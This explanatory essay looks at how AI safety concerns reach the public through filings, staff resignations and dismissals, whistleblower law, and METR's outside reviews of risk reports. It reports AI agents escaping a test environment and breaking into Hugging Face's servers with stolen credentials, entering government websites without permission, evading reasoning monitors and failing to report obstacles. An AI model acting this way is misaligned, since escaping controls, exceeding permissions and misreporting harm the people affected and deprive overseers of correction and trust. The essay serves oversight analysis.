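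A trustee who resigned for the same reason would leave no such record, because trustees are not directors of the company. If the trust removed a director without alleging misconduct, Anthropic would have to report the removal but not the reason. The trust's best way to warn the public through the filing system would be to have a director it had appointed resign in protest, with a letter. That would be an odd use of its powers, since it would give up a vote on the board, at least until it filled the seat.

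OpenAI is not publicly listed. It submitted a confidential draft filing in June 2026 without settling on a listing date (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In October, Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that investors expected it to list in 2027. Until it lists, a director could leave over safety without OpenAI having to say anything.

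Listing would not close the most important gap. The company selling shares would presumably be the public benefit corporation, and the chair of the Safety and Security Committee is barred from its board. This makes the chair more independent, but it also means that the disclosure rule in Item 5.02(a), which covers only directors, would not apply if the chair resigned because the company had defied the committee. OpenAI could fix this by promising to report the chair's departure as if the rule applied.

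| Body | Can it halt a release? | Must it announce a halt? | Would a member's resignation in protest require a filing that describes the dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes | No duty in the 2025 terms | Not now. After a listing, only for members who also leave the company's board |
| Anthropic's board | Yes, by instructing management | No specific duty on Form 8-K | Yes, if an executive officer knows of the dispute |
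| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | No, but it can replace most directors | No | No |

Form 8-K has no item for a halted release, though a publicly traded lab might have to discuss the halt in its regular reports if the delay was large enough to affect its business. Investors would then learn about the lost revenue, but not necessarily about the danger that prompted the halt.

Even if OpenAI had been a listed company in 2023, the filing rules would not have forced its directors to explain why they dismissed the chief executive. The company could have reported only that he had left and when. But if it had treated his removal from the board as one for cause, it would have had to describe the circumstances and let him publish a reply. The directors would therefore have had to decide, before acting, whether to make an accusation they were ready to support in public or dismiss him without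 one.

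## AI safety staff who resign, are dismissed or delay a release

The people who test an AI lab's models often see a danger before its directors do, but they can't halt a release or replace the chief executive. If they leave, the lab doesn't have to disclose why in a securities filing. Outsiders have to work out the reasons from social media posts, newspaper essays and the employer's replies, all of which were common in 2026.

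### The first wave, in 2024

In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where they had led the team studying how to control AI systems more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". About half of the company's safety staff had left by August, according to Fortune (2024).

Many of them left without explanation. One likely reason is that OpenAI had asked staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and had tied the agreements to their shares (Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and gave up shares that were about 85% of his family's net worth. He said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as AI approached human-level ability. By Spence's argument, his refusal was strong evidence of sincerity,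 because someone without a serious worry would have signed. The refusal did not reveal any particular hazard, and Kokotajlo still had a duty of confidentiality.

Because of the agreements, outsiders could also learn almost nothing from the quiet exits, though few knew this at the time. After protests, OpenAI said it would release former employees from the terms.

That spring, OpenAI had also dismissed a safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner. Its main stated reason was that he had leaked information by sharing a planning memo with outside researchers. He said the company told him he was fired rather than warned because of a different memo, about poor security. A similar dispute arose two years later.

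In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. They asked AI companies to drop non-disparagement terms, let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not punish anyone who went public after those channels had failed. Newton's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized them for calling OpenAI reckless but giving few details. Part of the signatories' complaint was that confidentiality agreements prevented them from giving details, but this left readers with little to judge the warning by except the number of signatures.

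OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Jacob Hilton, who signed the letter, credited the company for dropping the non-disparagement terms but said employees might still fear being fired and sued for damages.

### How much one departure can show

In one week of February 2026, a researcher left OpenAI after two years because of "deep reservations" about advertising in ChatGPT. She thought the ads could be used to manipulate people. The company also fired a safety executive who had opposed plans to allow AI erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false" (KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*). *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers were also leaving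 Anthropic with public warnings.

The two OpenAI cases differ in how much an outsider can check. The advertising plan was public, so readers could judge the researcher's objection without trusting her. In the executive's case, the company and the executive gave incompatible reasons, and checking either one would require personnel records that outsiders can't see.

OpenAI disbanded its 16-month-old Mission Alignment team that month and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title "chief futurist" (The Next Web). By mid-August, Achiam had left, as had safety systems head Johannes Heidecke, ethics head Chloé Bakalar and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams (Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026)). But people were also leaving other parts of the company. In April, its product chief, the head of its video app Sora and a senior technology executive left on the same day.

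A single resignation is weak evidence of a safety problem because some staff leave every year anyway. Suppose a lab has 30 safety researchers and 15% of them leave in a normal year. The chance that at least one leaves in any three months is then about 70%, even if nothing is wrong. If a serious problem made at least one resignation in that period certain, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.4, and a listener who had put the chance of such a problem at 5% should raise it to about 7%. Losing half the team in a year would be much stronger evidence, because only four or five people would normally leave. Even then, a reorganisation or a sale of employees' shares could produce a cluster of exits without any new danger.

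A resignation therefore has to come with something more, such as a large sacrifice, a reason others can check, or support from colleagues who stay.

### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Jacob Coxon announced on 7 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because no rival would be as responsible.

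Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that such resignations are common, but that this one was unusual because two senior employees who were staying at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of what Coxon, the departing researcher, had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026).

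Coxon did not claim to know of a hidden incident. His main inside information was about what people at the two companies believed, and colleagues could confirm that without revealing a test result or a trade secret. Hubinger and Marks also had something to lose, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. They may have risked little, though, because Anthropic has long presented itself as the lab most worried about safety.

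Their statements are good evidence of what senior safety staff think, but weaker evidence that those staff have seen something secret. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster from AI at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Most of those researchers had no access to a leading lab's unreleased models, so someone could reach Hubinger's figure from public information alone.

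Executives at both companies have denied that safety and capability inherently conflict. They say more powerful models usually follow users' intentions better, but can do more harm when they don't. This answers part of Coxon's complaint, but not his claim that competition sets the pace.

### David Robinson and the twelve safety reports

David Robinson led the safety reports for 12 launches during his three and a half years at OpenAI. After leaving, he wrote in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026 that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for care. He wanted labs to work like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with backup systems that catch human errors. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices (The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports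 quits* (2026)).

Robinson's main example was public, so readers could judge for themselves whether it supported his argument. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. His description of the culture was harder to check, but he was well placed to give it, because the person compiling a safety report sees which tests finish late and which questions nobody has time to answer.

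Robinson could have given a more specific warning by disowning part of a report, as lawyers do in a noisy withdrawal. The News International's account mentions no report that he disowned. That is only mildly reassuring about the twelve, because he may have thought his duty of confidentiality ruled out disowning a report, or may never have considered it.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In the week beginning 28 September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit AI evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. Wang was a programme manager who had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

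The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October, it said a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

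Korbak, Wang and Balesni had published their own account the day before in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. It was addressed to the company's Safety and Security Committee and two internal advisory groups on safety and mission. They denied leaking to *The Information*, which had reported on 1 September that OpenAI's Astra model might be harder to monitor. They also said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

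Each of them described a different dispute:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter says the company was still developing its policies as the investigation went on, and that he tried to follow them as they then stood.
- Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. According to the letter, he did this in discussion with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
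- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she said she had asked the IT department to remove it, without success. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. That conflicts with what Korbak says he was told in the meeting. He has nothing in writing, so only the people who were there know which version is right.

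According to reports later in October, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that had investigated the break-in alongside METR. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs. It adds that police had earlier arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, which may explain the company's concern about leaks. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) says the three had fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them.

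On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom and why that justified firing them, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They requested answers by 13 November. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the researchers say they never shared confidential company information outside OpenAI.

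### What would settle the dispute

OpenAI has not said which information the three mishandled, who received it or which policy they broke. It could have issued the same statement whether it had caught a damaging leak or wanted to remove awkward employees, so the statement is little evidence for either explanation.

The researchers have also left gaps. Their letter does not mention Signal or Greenblatt, and because they used disappearing messages, the best evidence for either side may no longer exist. Many people use that setting for ordinary privacy, and it proves nothing about what the researchers wrote. But it was a poor choice for people in contact with an outside investigator, because a full record might have cleared them.

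Both accounts could also be partly true. Korbak may have told METR something his managers had not approved while sincerely believing that the investigation required it. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI's agreement with the investigators covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. A researcher who answered a question just outside that scope could believe he was doing his job well, even if the company considered the answer a leak. Whether the rules were clear at the time therefore matters as much as what he said.

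Some of this would be easy to check without publishing secrets. The IT department should have a dated record of Wang's request. OpenAI would know which version of its policy on outside contact was in force when Korbak spoke to METR, and the executives who discussed Balesni's work could say whether they had approved it. The Safety and Security Committee, which received the letter, could examine all this and publish a short finding on whether the dismissals were related to safety concerns. Instead, the public statements came from the company, a party to the dispute.

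Even if OpenAI was entirely justified, the dismissals could discourage others. Wang wrote that staff would conclude that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". The three proposed a modest remedy, which was for OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside organisations. Unless staff know what they are allowed to say, many will say much less than that, and outsiders will have less reason than before to be reassured by the safety team's silence.

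### Warnings that events supported

The dispute over the dismissals drew attention away from the researchers' concerns, some of which others have confirmed. The researchers wrote that advanced models were becoming harder to monitor. Labs watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, which works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. According to the letter, Korbak's work had included looking for the cause of a drop in monitorability in "Astra-class models".

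OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly said much the same, calling this kind of monitoring "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". In its November safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI found that in some tests the model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). A listener can therefore judge this point without deciding whom to believe about the Signal chats.

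Casar's letter, citing the *New York Times*, says two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The Hugging Face break-in bore out the warning months later. On 29 October, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. That suggests better monitoring could have given staff time to stop it.

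The two employees used the internal channel that companies ask staff to use, and the public learned of their warning only after the damage was done. The lawmakers wrote that OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention the warning. An outsider who saw no resignations or complaints that spring would not have known that anyone was worried.

### The model OpenAI held back

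On 28 September, the start of the week it dismissed the three researchers, OpenAI said it was delaying a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance that against unauthorised behaviour (Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026)).

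OpenAI named the model, the type of problem and the people who had raised it, but kept the test results and methods private. The public learned roughly what was wrong without anyone having to resign or leak the results. This is about as good an outcome as a safety committee could hope for when it cannot publish its evidence.

The announcement was also believable because it went against OpenAI's commercial interests. OpenAI was due to hold its annual developer conference the next day and was competing with Anthropic for customers and investors, so it would normally have wanted to show off a model it considered ready. But OpenAI had other reasons to look careful. AI executives were about to meet President Trump under pressure to take responsibility for their models, and OpenAI had recently admitted that its agents had entered government websites without permission. The *Wall Street Journal*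 also reported the delay first, so it is unclear how much OpenAI would have volunteered.

Later events give some support to Jain's explanation. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the new model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. OpenAI seems to have used the intervening weeks to work on the problem it had named, though it ran these tests itself.

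The delay makes it harder to argue that OpenAI punishes all safety concerns, since it acted on one in the same week. But it does not clear the company over the dismissals, because a company can listen to its safety staff and still want to control whom they talk to. The concern that led to the delay had gone to managers, while the three researchers were in trouble, at least in part, over contact with outsiders.

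OpenAI also chose what to announce. It had paused training of its most capable models that month, and on 29 October the House Democrats asked it to continue the pause until there was independent oversight. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the pause ended on 1 October. The twenty House Democrats had been following the company closely, but appear not to have known this when they made their request.

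### Whom the law lets staff tell

The three researchers probably had no legal protection for talking to an outside safety group. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, says California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report inside their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. He adds that disclosures to outside safety organisations "probably shouldn't be" protected (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). A company could keep few secrets if staff could share them with any outside group they trusted. But the people best able to understand a technical warning often work at those groups.

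California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, added protection for employees of companies that develop the most advanced models if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic, roughly, if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

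*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who finds a danger while working on something else may not be covered, although California's general whistleblower law would still protect a report of suspected lawbreaking. The high threshold is also a problem, because the employees who warned about poor monitoring could have struggled to show that they were describing a specific catastrophic danger and not just careless testing.

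SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents it lists involve someone being hurt. A break-in that hurts nobody, like the one at Hugging Face, might count only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

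New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. The act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law protects employees who tell a supervisor or a public body about suspected lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An employee who reports such a danger does not have to show that anyone broke an AI law.

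The European Union offers whistleblowers the most protection. Since August 2026, its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and staff can report anonymously to the AI Office, which supervises the most capable models. The directive can also protect employees who go public if the authorities have failed to act in time, usually within three months, or if there is reason to believe the public is in imminent or manifest danger. But it applies to breaches of EU rules and protects people mainly through national employment law, so it may offer little protection to a researcher in San Francisco.

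The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025 with support from both parties, would protect staff and contractors who report AI dangers or violations to regulators, to Congress or inside the company. It would also stop companies from using contracts to waive those rights. Until something like it passes, federal law protects them only in certain cases. A 2016 law lets people give trade secrets to officials in confidence to report a suspected violation of the law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud, including to members of Congress. Anthropic's staff have had that protection since its shares began trading in November. The protection could cover a report that the company had misled investors about safety.

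| Law | Whom staff may tell | About what | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Catastrophic danger or a breach of the act | Anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 |
| New York labour law | Supervisors and public bodies | Lawbreaking or a substantial danger to public health or safety | Nothing automatically |
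| EU whistleblower directive | Employer, authorities and, in some cases, the public | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The warning itself, if the employee may go public |
| Proposed US federal act | Regulators, Congress and the employer | AI dangers and violations | Nothing automatically |

Under the American laws, an employee can give an official the full explanation but cannot safely give the public even part of it. California exempts both staff reports and companies' incident reports from its public records law. The exemption protects trade secrets and the people who report. But if the official does nothing, the public will not know there was a warning.

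A small change to the law could narrow that gap by protecting an employee who says publicly only "I have made a report to the attorney general under SB 53". The statement would reveal no test results, but listeners would still learn a good deal from it, because the act defines who may report and how serious the danger must be, and because the attorney general's office could confirm that it had received the report.

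## Outside reviewers who read what the public cannot

An employee who reports a danger to an official depends on that official to act, but an outside reviewer can address the public directly if the company has agreed beforehand to let it comment on evidence that stays secret. Anthropic has tried this since 2025 with METR, the nonprofit evaluator that later examined the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic shows METR the full text of a risk report and publishes a version with some passages removed. METR then says publicly whether it agrees with the report's conclusions. It also publishes a redaction attestation, which says whether Anthropic had good reason to remove those passages.

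### What Anthropic showed METR

The first review concerned sabotage, which Anthropic defines as actions an AI model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had concluded that the risk from its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small team received the draft report and the planned redactions on 20 August 2025. The team also received a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, samples of test data, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 fell below a danger threshold.

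METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including one about the model's written reasoning. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Nobody could have caught this by reading the public version, and it is probably the method's clearest benefit so far.

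METR could do little to check the other answers. It asked to interview employees who had not seen what Anthropic wrote, and Anthropic let it contact staff privately, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. METR found no substantial inconsistencies in that interview. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of Anthropic's safety policy, similarly criticizes the company's newer risk reports, which "still largely rely on self-reporting".

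METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It listed three significant objections and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* says the company's team largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern.

### Judging text that readers can't see

Anthropic asked METR to assess the redactions on four criteria:

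- **Scope:** what kind of material the company removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agrees with the reasons the company gives publicly.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether the missing text matters to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

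In October 2025, METR found the redactions fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filters data and trains models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and the state of some internal research. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers knew the rest of the text was complete. METR also accepted the two stated reasons for the redactions, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information. It thought publishing the missing details would do little for transparency or safety and might do harm.

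The materiality test covers only the reviewer's disagreements, so a reviewer who agreed with a report purely because of a hidden passage could truthfully answer that no redaction was material. METR avoided this problem by volunteering that its agreement depended partly on redacted details of how Opus 4 differed from an earlier model and from Opus 4.1. It also persuaded Anthropic to publish a summary.

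The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6 and was finished in March. Anthropic had made five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR said that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. It also said that the public safety label should have mentioned operational security, and that Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage with little downside. These small corrections show that a reviewer can dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted text. But METR did not say which passage Anthropic could partly publish, so readers could not press the company about it.

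A redaction attestation covers only text that was once in the report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions from METR privately, and METR did not judge whether those answers belonged in the public version. A company could therefore get a clean attestation by never putting awkward evidence in the report. To close this gap, the reviewer would also have to say whether anything it learned elsewhere should have been included.

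### Marking conclusions that rest on private evidence

In the March review, METR tried to show readers where private information had affected its opinion. It marked some objections "Issue resolved by private correspondence", meaning that it had withdrawn them after receiving an answer that was not in Anthropic's report. For example, Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models, and METR wanted to know why before counting this as good news. Anthropic gave an explanation privately that satisfied METR.

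Readers have to take such answers on trust, but they can see how much depends on them. In the March review, private answers removed two minor objections and reduced one significant objection to minor. Six significant objections remained. If the answers had removed every serious objection, readers could have learned little more from METR's agreement than that Anthropic could persuade METR.

Some of the private information was unflattering to Anthropic. The company told METR that one of Anthropic's experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable at the task than Anthropic had reported. METR published this. It became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had noticed.

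METR also published two versions of the March review, one of the draft it first received and one of the corrected report. METR (2026) recommends the first. Comparing them shows that Anthropic's revisions removed two significant objections and six minor ones. The October review gave only the totals, so readers could not see most of what METR had objected to before Anthropic made changes.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

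In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. On the key question, whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

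Five of the 16 participants at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected to Anthropic's summary and expected the company to correct it.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found the original report's evidence inadequate to establish its conclusion, and said METR "would likely disagree" with the conclusion on that evidence alone. METR agreed anyway, because its own tests suggested that the model was not capable enough and because nobody had credibly reported such automation in the months since the model's release.

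This is good evidence that METR does not agree automatically, since a reviewer anxious to please would not have rejected the company's argument. But anyone who heard only that METR agreed would have missed the more important finding. METR also relied on evidence that exists only after a release. It had done the same in March, when it said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer judging an unreleased model, like the one in the opening example, would have to depend much more on the company.

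### What the companies could keep out

Also in May 2026, METR published a report on the risk of AI agents deliberately causing harm inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence. One METR researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic with access to its internal systems, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report*.

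Here METR wrote the report itself, so the companies were redacting METR's words rather than their own. METR first gave each company a private report. METR (2026) says the companies could then approve which non-public evidence it disclosed but "had no editorial control". This power is narrower than a veto, but a company that refuses to release the evidence behind a criticism still makes the criticism look like opinion. Because the report covered four companies, one that withheld far more than the others might stand out, provided METR said how much each had withheld.

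The August investigation of the Hugging Face break-in gave OpenAI more say. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. OpenAI defined the dates it would cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. They left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and how good OpenAI's safeguards and its own inquiry were. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps. They could not query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems directly, but they could ask for more data.

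OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. In return, METR stated on the front page that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing "important to our conclusions". If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let the text mention it, METR could have changed that statement. Readers would then have known that something serious was missing, but not what it was. This arrangement suits an overseer who cannot explain a concern, but it works only if the company cannot block the unfavourable version of the statement.

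METR was unusually open about its dependence on companies' goodwill. It wrote that it needs strong working relationships with them and was aware that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. It said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. It also changed some of the emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback, but stood by its substantive conclusions. The report's findings are probably more trustworthy than its praise for OpenAI.

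A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes. OpenAI did describe the work in its technical report as a "third-party assessment" that would lead to an independent report. METR also wants more access than it got, and thinks outside experts should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

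Investigators also need employees who feel free to answer questions. Nine OpenAI researchers spoke to the team in some depth, but OpenAI later dismissed its technical contact for METR. Whatever the reason, the dismissal may make staff more guarded next time.

### Who pays and who chooses

METR relies mainly on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does get free access to their models, and it estimates that it spent about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits on the August investigation. Unlike an auditor, METR therefore has no fee to lose if it criticises a company, but it could lose the access it needs to do this work.

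By contrast, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), from Apollo Research, another evaluator, argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as in larger and better-established industries. Fees could support more reviewers and more thorough checks, but a reviewer paid by the company would also have that fee to lose by refusing to agree. A levy on all the leading labs, paid into a common fund, would avoid this added dependence on the company.

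The company also chooses the reviewer. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July requires the company to consult its board and get approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individual reviewers and their superiors also cannot have close personal relationships with anyone there.

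Anthropic has to arrange an outside review only if the trust requests one, or if the company has concluded that a model can fully automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and the public report omits so much that outsiders could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic's executives, its board or the trust can decide that the report omits that much. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted report and could object if the public version was misleading.

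Anthropic (2026) says the trust has been able to request a review of any risk report since April. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report, and thought it should at least do so next time. If the company mostly decides when a review happens, it can volunteer for the easy ones. All three of METR's reviews concerned models that both sides thought posed very little risk of catastrophe, so nobody has seen what happens when the reviewer thinks the risk is high and the company wants to release the model anyway.

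### Publishing over the company's objection

METR's non-disclosure agreement with Anthropic let the company check each review before publication. In 2025, the two sides understood informally that the check was only to prevent leaks, and Anthropic changed nothing. For the March and May 2026 reviews, Anthropic had an explicit right to veto publication. It did not use the veto, although METR reworded one minor point in March to reveal less about the model's training. METR says it wants future agreements to limit the company to redactions.

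Similarly, Anthropic's July policy promises that formal outside reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential, including concerns about Anthropic's conduct during the review. METR's reviews were pilots, so its contracts were less generous than the policy.

Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. This makes a missing review more informative, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that METR reviews 100 risk reports, ten of which badly understate a danger. It rejects eight of those ten, along with four of the 90 sound reports, and the companies veto publication of all 12 rejections. Another six reviews of sound reports never appear for harmless reasons, such as a dispute over trade secrets. Eight of the 18 missing reviews concern a report that understates a danger, so a reader who knew that a review had begun but never saw it published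 should raise the probability of a hidden danger from 10% to 44%. If nobody knew which reports METR had reviewed, readers could not distinguish those 18 from reports that were never reviewed. If there were 200 unreviewed reports, 10% of them also misleading, the probability would rise only to 13%.

The same example shows how dependence on goodwill would weaken a favourable review. METR's published agreement would cut the probability of a hidden danger from 10% to about 2%. But if fear of losing access led METR to reject only two of the ten misleading reports, its agreement would cut the probability only to about 9%. The published reviews would look the same in both cases, so readers can judge which case applies only from indirect evidence, such as METR's willingness to reject Anthropic's argument in May.

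METR has never refused to attest that a company's redactions were justified on the whole. If it did, readers could learn more from the refusal than from most resignations. METR could also object to a single redaction. Anthropic marks each redaction in its reports and states the reason for it, so METR could write that it did not accept the reason for the third one, and that the missing text affected its view of the risk. Readers would then know which part of the argument to doubt. Anthropic could respond by publishing the passage. If it insisted that the text had to stay secret, a second reviewer with the same access could read it and say whether METR was right.

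## Required forms and free judgment compared

A required form is a disclosure whose trigger, content and deadline a rule fixes in advance, while discretion leaves the overseer to decide whether, when and how to speak. Form 8-K is close to a pure required form, and Ron Wyden's speeches are close to pure discretion. METR's attestation falls between the two because Anthropic's four criteria fixed what it had to cover, but METR chose its own words and added points that Anthropic had not asked about.

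### The cases side by side

| Who warned | What it cost them | What outsiders heard | Who could check it | How soon facts emerged | Did events support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
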